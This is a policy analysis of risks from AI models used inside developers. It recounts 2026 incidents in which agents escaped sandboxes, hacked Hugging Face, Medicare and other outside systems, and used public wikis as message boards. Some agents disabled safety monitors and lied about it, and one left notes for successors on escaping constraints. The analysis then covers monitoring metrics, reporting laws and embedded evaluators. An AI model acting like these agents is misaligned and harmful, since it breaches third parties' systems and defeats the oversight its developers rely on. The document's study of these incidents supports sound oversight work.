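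This objection draws on a distinction between capability and power in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A system's capability is what it can do, while its power is what it can bring about in the world with the tools, permissions and resources it has. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people's power comes more from their tools than from raw intelligence, and that talk of superintelligence conflates capability and power. According to the blog post *Existential and/or Normal Technology* (dkalish), people who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable model is also more powerful, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulation determine whether it becomes so.

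They therefore favour controls that do not depend on the model having good aims, such as auditing, fail-safes, and the principle of least privilege, which gives a system only the access its task requires. This is a strong argument against the claim that a capable model is dangerous merely because it exists, since all the routes to irreversible harm from inside a developer depend on access. A system with no outside connection and no permission to change training code could not use most of them.

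The case for expecting slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology* is weaker inside a developer. In a slide presentation of the same name, Narayanan separates the invention of a capability, its development into products, and its gradual spread as people adopt it and adapt to it. He stresses the big gap between models and products. But a developer can use its own model without turning it into a product, and its engineers can tolerate faults that customers would not. It can give the model access to research systems in a day, while the same model might take years to change how hospitals or factories work. Limiting the model to the access each task requires (least privilege) would still reduce the danger, but it conflicts with the main commercial reason for using the model internally, since a system with broader access can do more of the research.

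People could lose the ability to correct a system well before it used any physical resources of its own, which is the main reply to the objection about factories. Scott Alexander, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that automating AI research avoids most physical bottlenecks, such as the time it takes to build factories. There could then be a data centre full of superintelligent systems in a world that is "otherwise unchanged". Consumers might not even have very good AI products, because the companies would rather use their resources to speed up research. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, robot factories start to multiply only in 2028, after people have lost control. People help build them because investors expect large profits and officials believe the AI is safe.

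The reply assumes that people will keep supplying the system with power and chips until it no longer needs their help. It also assumes that, in the meantime, the developer will not replace the system with a successor that has different aims, and that no rival system will expose it or become strong enough to stop it.

The most questionable assumption is that nobody will find convincing evidence in time that the system is misaligned. OpenBrain puts Agent-4's successor to work in November 2027, and in December people in the story could probably still switch it off, but they don't try because they trust it. In the more than two years before it turns on them, suspicious researchers, rival companies and foreign intelligence agencies would have strong reasons to look for proof. If any of them could find it and persuade the authorities to act, December 2027 would not have been the point of no return.

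A system that had copied itself elsewhere would depend less on trust, because some copies might survive after people discovered what it was doing. But those copies would lose the developer's data centres and have to find chips and electricity while people were looking for them. The objection about physical resources is therefore stronger against an escaped system than against one that its developer still trusts and supplies.

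## What the incidents of 2026 show

In 2025, Stix's and Kokotajlo's groups could only guess how a model might do harm from inside its developer. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed real cases in which models in training, testing or internal use acted outside the company without permission. Most of these models had no customers, and the harm to outsiders did not depend on selling them.

### A model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

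The unreleased model that posted its benchmark results on GitHub was the one OpenAI had built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains how this happened. OpenAI was testing the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to report this only on Slack, the company's workplace chat, but the contest's instructions were to publish on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, and spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so.

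OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. A confined system had therefore influenced research outside its developer, including work by a rival's model.

OpenAI noticed this and other problems because it had limited the model's internal use and was monitoring it. While staff had no access to the model, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole working session instead of judging each action separately. OpenAI told the public on 20 July, several weeks after it had restored limited access and, by Transformer's count, at least ten weeks after the posting.

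### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known break-in began when OpenAI tested the hacking skill of several models on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the damage to a research model that the company never intended to release, which was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Both models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have.

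The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some tasks may have no known solution. The agents, each a running copy of a model with its own task, seldom gave up. They reached the internet, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and searched other companies' computers for answers. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% were among the unsolved 198. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but they assumed in their reasoning that the grading program would also check how they had found it. The program did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

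OpenAI had its first chance to notice in late May, about six weeks before the attack, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed a shared internal service. The security team repaired it and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

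The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Over the next two days they ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The company caught and contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement, and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

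An alert at OpenAI on 19 July, eight days after the break-in, flagged suspicious activity in the company's own network. Investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July. People familiar with the investigation gave a similar account in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, saying that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had learned of it.

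OpenAI locked away the research model's weights. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports a two-week pause and gives another reason for it, early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

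Outsiders had also noticed an earlier case from June, in which OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board. When the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages, one agent made a backup that would survive longer. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that outside researchers traced some of the traffic to OpenAI. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that the company did not disclose the incident for weeks while it dealt with the aftermath of the July attack.

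### Breaches found in old records

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found six runs in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest run dated from April. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

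The tests were hacking exercises against fictional companies. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that helped run the tests, they did. The models therefore treated real computers as part of the exercise.

The models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on, eventually reaching a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Early in its reasoning, it noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it then concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged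 by the newest model's behaviour, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, adds that the incidents led to a temporary halt in training.

OpenAI searched billions of its own training and test runs and found a breach in Australia. An internal agent was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It read some internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

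The breach happened on 18 June. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, 54 days later, and emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, on 10 September. The government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened, or 83 by Australian dates, since it was already 19 June there when the agent got in.

Some of the later delay was on the Australian side. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, says the email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff opened it almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

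*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents also went beyond their instructions on US government websites that summer. In one case they found developers' access keys for Department of Education data, and in another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and reposted it elsewhere. They do not appear to have disclosed anything confidential. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI, says agents apparently from OpenAI also tried and failed to hack the Education Department's site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

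### The training run of 20 September

By September, OpenAI was monitoring its training runs much more closely. On 20 September, an agent in training was looking for information about the writer of a blog post. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it reached the live internet and asked an outside chatbot more than 18 questions. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today.

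Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, which was wrong, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, which it did in this case.

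OpenAI abandoned that model, although its training already penalised what the agent had done. It also paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would resume only after confirming that the route to the internet was closed and doing further security testing. Condon notes that the decision came on 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing the incidents on US government sites. OpenAI itself gave the training run as the reason.

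### What registered the incidents

The table compares the five main cases. For Anthropic, the times run from the earliest breach, which happened on an unspecified day in April.

| Case | Date | Was the model public? | What registered it first | Time until the developer knew | Time until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting on GitHub | By mid-May | No | Monitoring of limited internal use | Not established | At least ten weeks |
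| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | The main one was not | The victim | 8 days to an alert, 9 to the connection | 5 days by the victim, 10 by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three breaches | April to July | One was an internal research model; the others were Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's search of old records | 12 to 16 weeks | 13 to 17 weeks |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | No, an internal agent | OpenAI's search of old records | 54 days | 84 days, to the Australian government |
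| Training run | 20 September | No, still in training | An automated monitor | 15 minutes | About 5 days |

None of these cases could have triggered a milestone based on growth, employment or profit. If each of the five cost the companies and agencies involved $50 million, which is probably an overestimate, the total of $250 million would be less than 0.001% of US output. Much of that spending would not add to GDP anyway, because a company's payments to security investigators count as a cost of producing what it sells.

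OpenAI's training pauses are just as hard to find in economic statistics. National accounts value research at cost, and the company still had to pay for its researchers and chips, so two weeks without training would look much like two weeks of progress. OpenAI might even have taken longer to reach a profit milestone, since safety failures delay releases and can put customers off.

On 7 August, while GPT-6 Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI determined that the model might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities and extended its strictest monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools. But a different and presumably weaker model had broken into Hugging Face almost four weeks earlier, so the Critical threshold was too high to provide warning of an attack on that scale.

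### How far the incidents support the claim

The break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare show that a model can harm outsiders before any outsider can use it. They are much weaker evidence that a model could take people past a point of no return.

None of the models showed a decisive ability. Hugging Face contained an attack by a swarm of agents that sometimes got in each other's way, and Anthropic says its models used only basic techniques. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July, the same day that an alert led staff to start shutting them down. This fits METR's judgement earlier in the year that agents could start small unauthorised operations but not make them robust. None of the systems came close to doing all of its developer's research, either. The improvement posted on GitHub was real, but it was for a contest about small models.

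The evidence about the agents' aims is less reassuring. Most of them were looking for test answers, and some refused to join the attack on Hugging Face or took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. But OpenAI found that others stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. The instrumental convergence hypothesis predicts this behavior from systems with limited assignments. Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for its successors, on how to get free of the company's constraints. Of the behavior in these cases, leaving those notes comes closest to a plan that outlasts a single task, though it is far from a bid for lasting power.

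A sceptic could attribute most of the incidents to artificial conditions. Anthropic had wrongly told its models that they were offline, and OpenAI had given its agents tasks they could not solve. When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This is a good reason not to treat the July attack as typical of models in everyday use.

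But developers run models without the usual safeguards to find out what the models can do, so these conditions are normal before release. They also run models so often that rare failures matter. Anthropic's six bad runs, about one in 23,500, breached three organisations. Failures also happen outside hacking exercises, as the Medicare agent's did.

Training may also have made the July attack more likely. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. The doubtful step in Stix and colleagues' account of how a system might gradually start evading oversight was that a developer would reward the habit without noticing. OpenAI appears to have done this, at least for cheating on tasks.

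People found these cases and made them public, which is the strongest evidence that this stage does not have to go unnoticed. Detection also improved quickly. OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through its newer monitoring system, and Business Today reports that the replay triggered an alert about 30 minutes after the point where the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitors, so the replay is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar incident.

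Victims were a less reliable source of warning. Hugging Face and the wiki's administrator noticed on their own, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not. Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI's email. Investigators could reconstruct much of what happened because the models wrote out their reasoning, including their doubts about whether an action was allowed. A model that concealed its reasoning would be harder to catch, and any case in which one went undetected would be missing from this record.

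Companies largely decided for themselves what to disclose. A legal commentator quoted by Transformer thought that even the Hugging Face attack would not be reportable under the state laws then in force or on the way. In September OpenAI adopted a voluntary reporting policy, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published six more cases with it (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

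The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under the same policy, disclosed on 20 October that two agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding work on 3 and 6 October. OpenAI also said that one of them had then denied it. The company had no satisfying explanation. The incidents affected nobody outside OpenAI, according to IANS's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), so there was no outside victim to report them.

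## Measures, reporting rules and outside access that could register the stage

The public learned that two of OpenAI's agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring in October 2026 because OpenAI chose to publish the cases. Formal safety testing might never have revealed them, since many developers' policies focus on testing models before public release.

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that testing a model just before its public deployment is too late. Testing before sale suits cars, toys and medical devices because they mainly endanger their users, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while still inside the company. The essay therefore compares AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strong security measures long before deployment.

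The essay says developers should, at a minimum, test a model for dangerous capabilities before staff use it widely. They should also forecast what their next model will be able to do, and avoid developing one that their safeguards can't handle. The essay also recommends monitoring internal use, publishing the rules for it and protecting whistleblowers better.

Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before wide internal use, according to Charnock and colleagues. But a developer may give a system new tools, longer assignments or further training a week after such a test, and the result then no longer describes the system in use. To notice these changes, the developer has to keep measuring the system while it works.

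### Five measures of automated research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Its first author is Alan Chan of the research group GovAI, not the Chan who wrote METR's essay. Several metrics concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check while leaving fewer people who understand it. It can also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. Five of the metrics are especially relevant to a confined system.

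AI research evaluations test a model on tasks such as reproducing published papers, running experiments and choosing which idea to investigate. They can provide an early warning because a developer can run them before anyone relies on the system. If a confined system were well ahead of the company's public model, its scores should be higher too. But most current tests cover software engineering, and real research has vaguer goals and takes longer. The system may also have seen the answers in its training data. Tests can also become too easy. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the ceiling of all Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, so a stronger model could hardly have scored higher.

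Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how researchers spend their time with software that uses AI to classify what is on each researcher's screen. As a confined system took over more work, researchers would spend less time writing code and more time instructing agents and reviewing their output. However, the software can't distinguish a careful review from a quick look, and it misses thinking done away from the computer. A fall in review time could mean either that staff are using AI less or that they have stopped checking what it does.

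The measure of AI use in high-stakes decisions is a survey of managers. When they approve a training run or divide computing power between teams, they would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation they adopted without significant changes, and how they checked its work. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain's managers gradually defer to their model's advice, and this survey could reveal such a change as it happened. But managers might understate the AI's role to protect their reputations, or fail to realise how much its analysis had influenced them. The survey also doesn't measure whether the decisions were good.

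One measure is how a developer splits its computing among training, experiments, internal use of finished models and service to customers. If a system used only inside the company did more of the research, the internal share would probably rise, especially relative to the computing that serves customers. Developers already track computing closely to control costs, so they would mainly need to classify it. But the split doesn't show how much work the computing does. If better software halves the number of chips each agent needs, a company can double its agents without changing the split. The internal share can also rise because customers are leaving.

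In an incident of AI subversion, an AI system tries to undermine real research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment or hiding its misbehaviour. For each incident, the company would record what the system tried to do, how staff found out, how serious it was and whether it looked deliberate. A low count could mean that the system behaves well or that it evades the monitors. To help distinguish the two, Chan and colleagues propose a separate experiment, in which a company instructs a model to attempt sabotage and measures how often its monitors catch it. If the monitors catch 40% of the staged attempts and four real ones, the company can roughly estimate that there were ten real attempts. The true number could be much higher if a system hides its actions better when it acts on its own than when it is told to misbehave.

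Except for the research evaluations, these measures mostly register automation that has already happened. They may also barely change at the most important moment, when AI takes over the last human task. AI's measured share of the work then rises only slightly, even if research speeds up as sharply as Amdahl's law allows.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive figures, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. Combining the figures protects trade secrets but can hide a large change at a single developer. Suppose five developers of equal size each use 10% of their computing for internal agents, and one then raises its share to 40%. The industry average rises only to 16%.

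### What developers would disclose

Charnock and colleagues list what a developer should disclose about its internal models. For capabilities, the list includes scores on research benchmarks, the share of internal computing that runs these models, and any area where the models are far ahead of public ones. For usage, it includes the tasks staff assign and how long agents typically run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days). Developers would also describe their safeguards and how they tested them, who may use the models, and which uses they prohibit.

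If a company will not disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to its training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

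The question about human review is probably the most useful because its answer is a number that can change months before anything goes wrong. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how long each internal deployment had been running, but gave that question lower priority. Without that information, outsiders still could not calculate a release gap.

One objection is that disclosure would help competitors. Figures on computing could reveal a company's research strategy, and news of a training run could reach rivals long before the model's release. The proposed remedy is to give regulators and auditors the details first, and to publish only summaries or delayed information. Disclosure might also make companies race, if one company sees a rival moving computing into automated research and does the same. Charnock and colleagues would restrict figures that could have this effect to regulators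 and to third parties who sign confidentiality agreements. These are reasonable answers, but they mean the public may not see some of the best evidence about a confined system.

Secrecy also has a security purpose, because a detailed description of a company's monitors could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid them. Charnock and colleagues respond that general methods of alignment training are fairly safe to publish, and that companies can share details of the monitors through secure channels. As an example of outside access improving security, they cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

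Reputation is harder to deal with, because a company that expects to publish unflattering findings has a reason not to look for them. Confidential reviews reduce this problem, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such reviews can't stop a regulator from finding the company's practices inadequate. They think companies still benefit from finding weaknesses before those weaknesses cause an incident.

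One proposal is for developers to report whenever their internal use of AI changes significantly, or every 90 days if that is sooner. A separate periodic report would cover more than a section in a system card, because developers publish system cards only when they release a model and may leave out ongoing research.

Outsiders may be unable to check what these reports contain. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later compare published safety policies with the facts. That deterrent depends on the facts becoming known, which is least likely when no outsider can use the model.

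### What the law requires

Among the laws that *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* examined in January 2026, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use most explicitly. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so they require public reports on new models only for releases. They impose separate duties for internal use. RAISE is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

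Under both laws, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must review its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it "extensively" in-house. It must also send regulators a confidential quarterly summary of its assessments of internal risk, and say in any incident report whether internal use was involved.

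RAISE also requires developers to register with the state and renew every two years, which SB 53 does not require. SB 53 requires developers to give staff who manage critical risks an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, and to update them monthly on the investigation. RAISE has no equivalent whistleblower protection.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
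| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, explicitly | Yes, explicitly | Probably, but the question is open |
| Regular information for regulators | Confidential quarterly summaries | Confidential quarterly summaries | A high-level safety framework; detailed reports when a model is placed on the market |
| Who decides when a change to a model matters? | The developer | The developer | Mainly the developer |
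| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same circumstances | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The EU AI Act doesn't say clearly whether it covers internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a December 2025 legal commentary by Matteo Pistillo, argues that it could. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". An American developer that gives staff in its Dublin office a system it uses only internally arguably meets that definition.

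The Act also covers placing an AI system or model on the market. Pistillo notes that supply can be free of charge and that related EU rules include goods a company uses in its own business. The European Commission's guidelines give a model used for internal processes as an example of one that a company has placed on the market.

Two exceptions limit this reading. The Act excludes systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system enters service or reaches the market. Pistillo concludes that the Act could cover a confined system once staff start using it, unless the scientific exception applies, but probably does not cover the research before then.

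*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models is research aimed at a product, which contradicts the claim a developer might make that its automated AI researcher exists only for science. The paper's reading is the more natural one, although the boundary between scientific and product research is still untested.

The Code of Practice details how companies that sign it can comply with the Act. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk and requires companies to assess such risks throughout a model's life. Its detailed Model Reports must describe how a company has used a model, including to develop other models, but they are due only when the company places the model on the market. For models that stay inside the company, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* predicts that regulators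 will receive mainly a high-level account of safety procedures.

A recital in the Act also counts a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system that enters service. If that includes systems for the provider's own staff, a confined model may need a full report after all. Whether European regulators learn what such a model can do may therefore depend on how they interpret this recital.

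### Three gaps in the rules

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies three problems with these rules. Their scope is ambiguous, they assess systems at fixed points although internal systems keep changing, and regulators don't know enough to check compliance.

Neither of the two state laws defines "extensively", so the word could refer to the number of users, the hours a model works or how much the company relies on it. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a larger gap. It would require developers to give the government code, training data and model weights on request, but its ban on deploying a system without complying would apply only when the system leaves the developer's custody.

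Assessments at fixed times can miss important changes because staff can train an internal system further, connect it to other systems or make several versions of it at any time. Suppose a developer assesses a system in January and changes it a little every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, but the developer can treat each change as too small to report. The next quarterly summary might mention the overall change, but neither state law requires the developer to submit the underlying test results.

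Regulators often need information about a system before they can establish their right to demand that information. If the system is used only inside its developer, there are no outside users who could supply it. The state can learn from registration under RAISE which companies to ask, but not which internal models they have. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* contrasts this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data.

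After an incident, a state can use broader laws. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws over the attack on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself and they are not confirmed attacks. No court has ruled on the state's claims. California also alleges that the full extent of the risk is unknown because OpenAI lacks transparency, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge and that it had worked openly to address it.

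A lawsuit can obtain information that a quarterly summary leaves out, but in this case it came four months after the attack. To learn about a dangerous system before it harms anyone, a regulator needs people who already have access to the company.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

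Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic staff can speak to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

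METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic gives a middle tier of evaluators less information but lets them publish without permission. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* thinks the comparison shows how small the team is, since large banks have whole teams of examiners and established procedures. Six people will certainly miss things at a company where agents work around the clock, and the arrangement is voluntary, unlike bank supervision. But a team that can follow internal conversations is more likely to hear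 about a problem nobody thought to test for.

OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes many of the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Duration | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
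| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a broader test of its monitors agreed only provisionally | Not established | Not established |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests late in training | Six weeks; both sides intend about eight more in early 2027 | Nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training runs | Not established | General findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

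Apollo's assignment comes closest to measuring what a confined system does. It will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. OpenAI may redact evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may also report any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something.

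Transluce will have access to some unreleased models, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limitation. The public could learn about weaknesses in tests of released models but not what Transluce found about a model used only inside its developer.

The agreements also fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might deter employees who suspect that managers are hiding something.

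thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the agreements a retreat, and said that they make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. These critics have a dispute with the company, since it reportedly fired them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. But the published terms support their main complaint. Nobody would describe an employee who needed approval to speak to colleagues as having ordinary employee access.

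OpenAI responded that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the assessments support its White House Accord commitments, which include independent assessment of its safety controls. The agreements may well satisfy the accord while falling short of the September promise. They still give outsiders access to unreleased models, training records and monitoring systems, and they could become more useful if OpenAI extends them.

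### A developer with flat revenue

Suppose a fictional company called Calder starts using a confined system for AI research on 1 January 2027. It has staff in California, New York and Dublin. Its revenue stays at $1 billion a quarter and it buys no new chips. Better software lets it serve the same customers with fewer chips, so it assigns the spare ones to its research agents.

| | 1 January | 1 April | 30 June | 28 September |
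|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing that serves customers | 60% | 52% | 42% | 30% |
| Computing for internal agents | 10% | 18% | 28% | 40% |
| Typical time an agent works without human steering | 1 hour | 6 hours | 1 day | 4 days |
| Changes to the training code per week | 1,000 | 1,800 | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| Share that no person reviews | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The remaining 30% of computing goes to training and experiments throughout. In September, agents still check one another's work, but people no longer see most of it. The next table assumes that Calder measures honestly and that each instrument exists.

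| Instrument | When it reports | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and chip purchases | Every quarter | No change |
| Tests before public release | Never, unless Calder plans a release | Nothing |
| AI research evaluations | January | A higher score than the public model's |
| Researchers' use of time | Monthly | More time spent on review until the summer, then little change |
| Survey of high-stakes decisions | August, when managers approve a large training run | The system proposed the plan and managers adopted it almost unchanged |
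| Split of computing | Within days | A steady rise in internal use |
| Subversion incidents | When monitors catch one | Four in the first quarter and four in the third |
| The report Charnock and colleagues propose | 1 April, 30 June and 28 September | Human review down from 95% to 80%, 60% and 40% |
| SB 53 and RAISE summaries | Every quarter, in confidence | Calder's own assessment of the risk |
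| EU safety framework | When Calder writes or updates it | A general account of its procedures; more only if regulators treat the system as placed on the market |
| A six-week assessment from 1 February, on Transluce's terms | After mid-March | Conditions early in the year, and nothing public about the confined system |
| Resident evaluators, on METR's terms at Anthropic | At any time after they arrive | Possibly the decline in review, if they notice it |

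Some of these reports would be accurate but misleading. Between January and September, the number of changes at Calder that nobody reviews rises from 50 a week to 2,400. The number that staff review also rises, from 950 a week to 1,600. If each review takes the same time, a report of the hours spent on oversight would show an increase of about two-thirds, which sounds like an improvement.

The incident count is also misleading. It was the same in the first and third quarters, although agents used about 2.4 times as much computing in the third. Either the system misbehaved less often relative to the computing it used, or the monitors missed a larger share of its misbehavior. Calder could start to find out which by staging sabotage attempts in both quarters and comparing how many its monitors caught.

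Reports at fixed intervals work better here than reports triggered by a significant change. The share of unreviewed changes rises by about 1.4 percentage points a week, so managers could honestly regard every week as ordinary and might never file a triggered report. The 90-day report records the rise whether or not they notice it. Triggered reports are still useful for a sudden jump in capability, which the 90-day report might not cover until almost three months later.

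The state laws might miss the change for a similar reason. Calder must review its safeguards when it decides to use the system "extensively", but it could date that decision to January, when agents used 10% of its computing power, or to June, when they used 28%. A definition based on observable facts would remove much of this discretion. For example, the duty could apply once agents work for a day without human steering, or once more than a quarter of changes to training code go unreviewed. Any such threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and a company could stay just below it, but an auditor could check it.

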